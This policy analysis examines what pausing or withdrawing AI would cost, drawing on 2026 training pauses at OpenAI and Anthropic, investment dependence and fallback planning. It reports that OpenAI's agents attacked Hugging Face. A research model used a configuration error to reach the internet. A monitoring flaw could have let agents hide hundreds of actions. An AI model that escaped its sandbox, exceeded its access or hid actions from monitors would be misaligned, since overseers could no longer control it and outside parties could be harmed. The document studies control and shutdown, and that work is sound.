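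Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. The hypothesis of permanent disempowerment needs separate evidence that each of these would disappear. A drop in hiring of junior programmers, for instance, would support the early economic steps but would be almost no evidence of whether voters could reverse them. The economic mechanism is plausible, but the claim that the loss would be permanent has much less support.

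### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

Mowshowitz thinks stopping people from *using* AI would take far more coordination than stopping companies from developing it, because every firm and country that uses it has its own reason to continue. Two leading companies paused some of their development in 2026, which provides some evidence about stopping development, the easier of the two.

OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its own AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI stopped its most advanced models in research clusters from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet. It assessed each job before letting it resume, and many were still waiting in mid-August. It also paused reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to change how a model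 behaves, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

The work caused significant costs and delays, but customers kept their service. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes the August measures as "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that the pause lasted 11 days and also covered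 "internal inference", meaning the company's own use of these models.

OpenAI's researchers, who were already using agents heavily in August, therefore lost models that some of them had probably been using every day. Comparing what the researchers achieved before and during those 11 days could give one of the best measurements of dependence so far, though they may have switched to older models. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

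Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model from November until at least January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic's current models remain available. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to projects such as alignment, or making AI behave as people intend. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

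Smaller research projects continue at Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. By 3 December, neither company had reported withdrawing a widely used model as part of these measures.

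These pauses show that an AI company can interrupt expensive work for days or weeks and then resume it. They are weak evidence about withdrawing a system that people already use, because customers kept the systems they had and only missed improvements. OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop the *deployment* of any system it can't make safe enough, but these pauses didn't test that part of the promise. Its planned withdrawal of models from Cursor would have been a small test if it had gone ahead. Italy's ban on ChatGPT is a better example of withdrawal than these pauses, even though it came so early in ChatGPT's history.

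### Depending on AI investment

An electrician who wires data centres may lose his job if companies stop building them, even if he never uses AI. A hospital that can't schedule operations without AI needs AI's output but doesn't depend on the construction.

The earlier forecast of $2.5 trillion in worldwide AI spending for 2026 suggests how much money is involved. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November 2026, more than any company before it. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and then fell to around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News. Investors lost about $700 billion on paper from the peak, but customers could still use Claude as before.

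Estimates of how much AI investment adds to American growth depend heavily on the method. In a hypothetical economy that produces $30 trillion a year and grows by 2 per cent, output rises by $600 billion. If AI investment rises by $300 billion in the same year, the increase appears to account for half of that growth. But if 60 per cent of the extra investment buys imported chips and machines, only $120 billion pays for production at home, which is a fifth of growth. Ignoring imports can therefore make an economy look much more reliant on AI investment than it is.

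Growth also depends on the change in investment, not its level. If companies spend $800 billion again the next year, AI investment adds nothing to growth, even though electricians have as much work as before. If companies cut spending to $400 billion and imports account for the same share of the cut, domestic production falls by $160 billion, about half a per cent of GDP. The loss grows as people who lose their jobs spend less.

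Many people therefore have reason to resist a slowdown even where users could easily replace AI. They include shareholders, banks that have lent to data-centre companies, towns that tax data centres, and ministers who face an election during a recession. The owner of a subtitling company might be willing to hire translators again but still oppose a pause because her pension fund owns AI shares.

For these people, a pause in training can be more alarming than the withdrawal of an old model, because much of the value of AI companies depends on what investors expect from future models. The 2026 pauses are therefore more informative about investment than about use. Anthropic announced its delay only 11 days after it went public, when it was under pressure to satisfy investors, and said that launch delays had been costly. But it chose the delay itself and expected it to last about six weeks. Investors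 might fight much harder against a year-long stop ordered by a government.

Dependence on AI investment is easier to relieve than dependence on AI's output. A government can pay unemployed builders or bring forward other construction work, but it can't restore a clerk's forgotten skills within a month. Officials estimating the cost of a pause or withdrawal should not add the fall in share prices to the lost output, because share prices partly reflect the same losses.

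### How to keep withdrawal possible

Tested fallbacks lower the cost of each day without AI. Suppose that keeping them in hospitals, banks and other essential services would cut the national cost of a stop from $20 billion to $5 billion a day. A 30-day stop would then cost $170 billion instead of $620 billion. Fallbacks that cost $10 billion a year to maintain would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of needing such a stop was above 10/450, or about 2.2 per cent. They would also reduce the damage from ordinary outages, which are much more likely.

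A single bank gains little from making a national pause in AI use manageable, so it has a reason to leave that work to others. A rule for all banks would solve that problem within one country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest stronger rules, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more such rules cost firms, the harder firms will try to avoid them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't. A requirement to rehearse a fallback should meet less resistance than a limit on AI use, because firms can comply and still use as much AI as they like for most of the year.

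Experts are needed both to do the work by hand and to judge when a stop is necessary, which was Wiener's problem. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes when its monitoring system finds signs of dangerous behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is practical for OpenAI because pausing one training job causes fairly little disruption, but a hospital could hardly follow it without a fallback. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing it covers, and it isn't complete. The Straits Times reports that outside evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has since repaired the flaw.

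Officials may not have to stop everything. Suppose that AI agents with internet access account for only $3 billion of the $20 billion daily cost but for 80 per cent of the danger. Stopping only those agents for 30 days, with the same recovery cost, would cost

30 × 3 + 20 = 110

Because this partial stop removes 80 per cent of the danger, it is worthwhile once the total expected harm exceeds about $138 billion ($110 billion divided by 0.8). The threshold for stopping everything is $620 billion. OpenAI did something similar after July. It first stopped the jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then restored them one at a time. A government could likewise stop hospital scheduling last and restore it first.

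A staged shutdown works only if suppliers can tell one use from another and the danger doesn't spread to the uses they leave running. If the danger is moving too quickly to shut down in stages, officials have to stop everything at once, and how much disruption this causes will depend on which fallbacks people have already rehearsed.

Stopping a model is least disruptive before anybody relies on it. UA.News reports that Amodei wants federal law to require government agencies or licensed independent organisations to test new models, and to let a regulator ban the release of any that is too dangerous. A regulator with that power would still need a plan for a model that passed its tests but proved dangerous two years later, when half the country's hospitals were using it.
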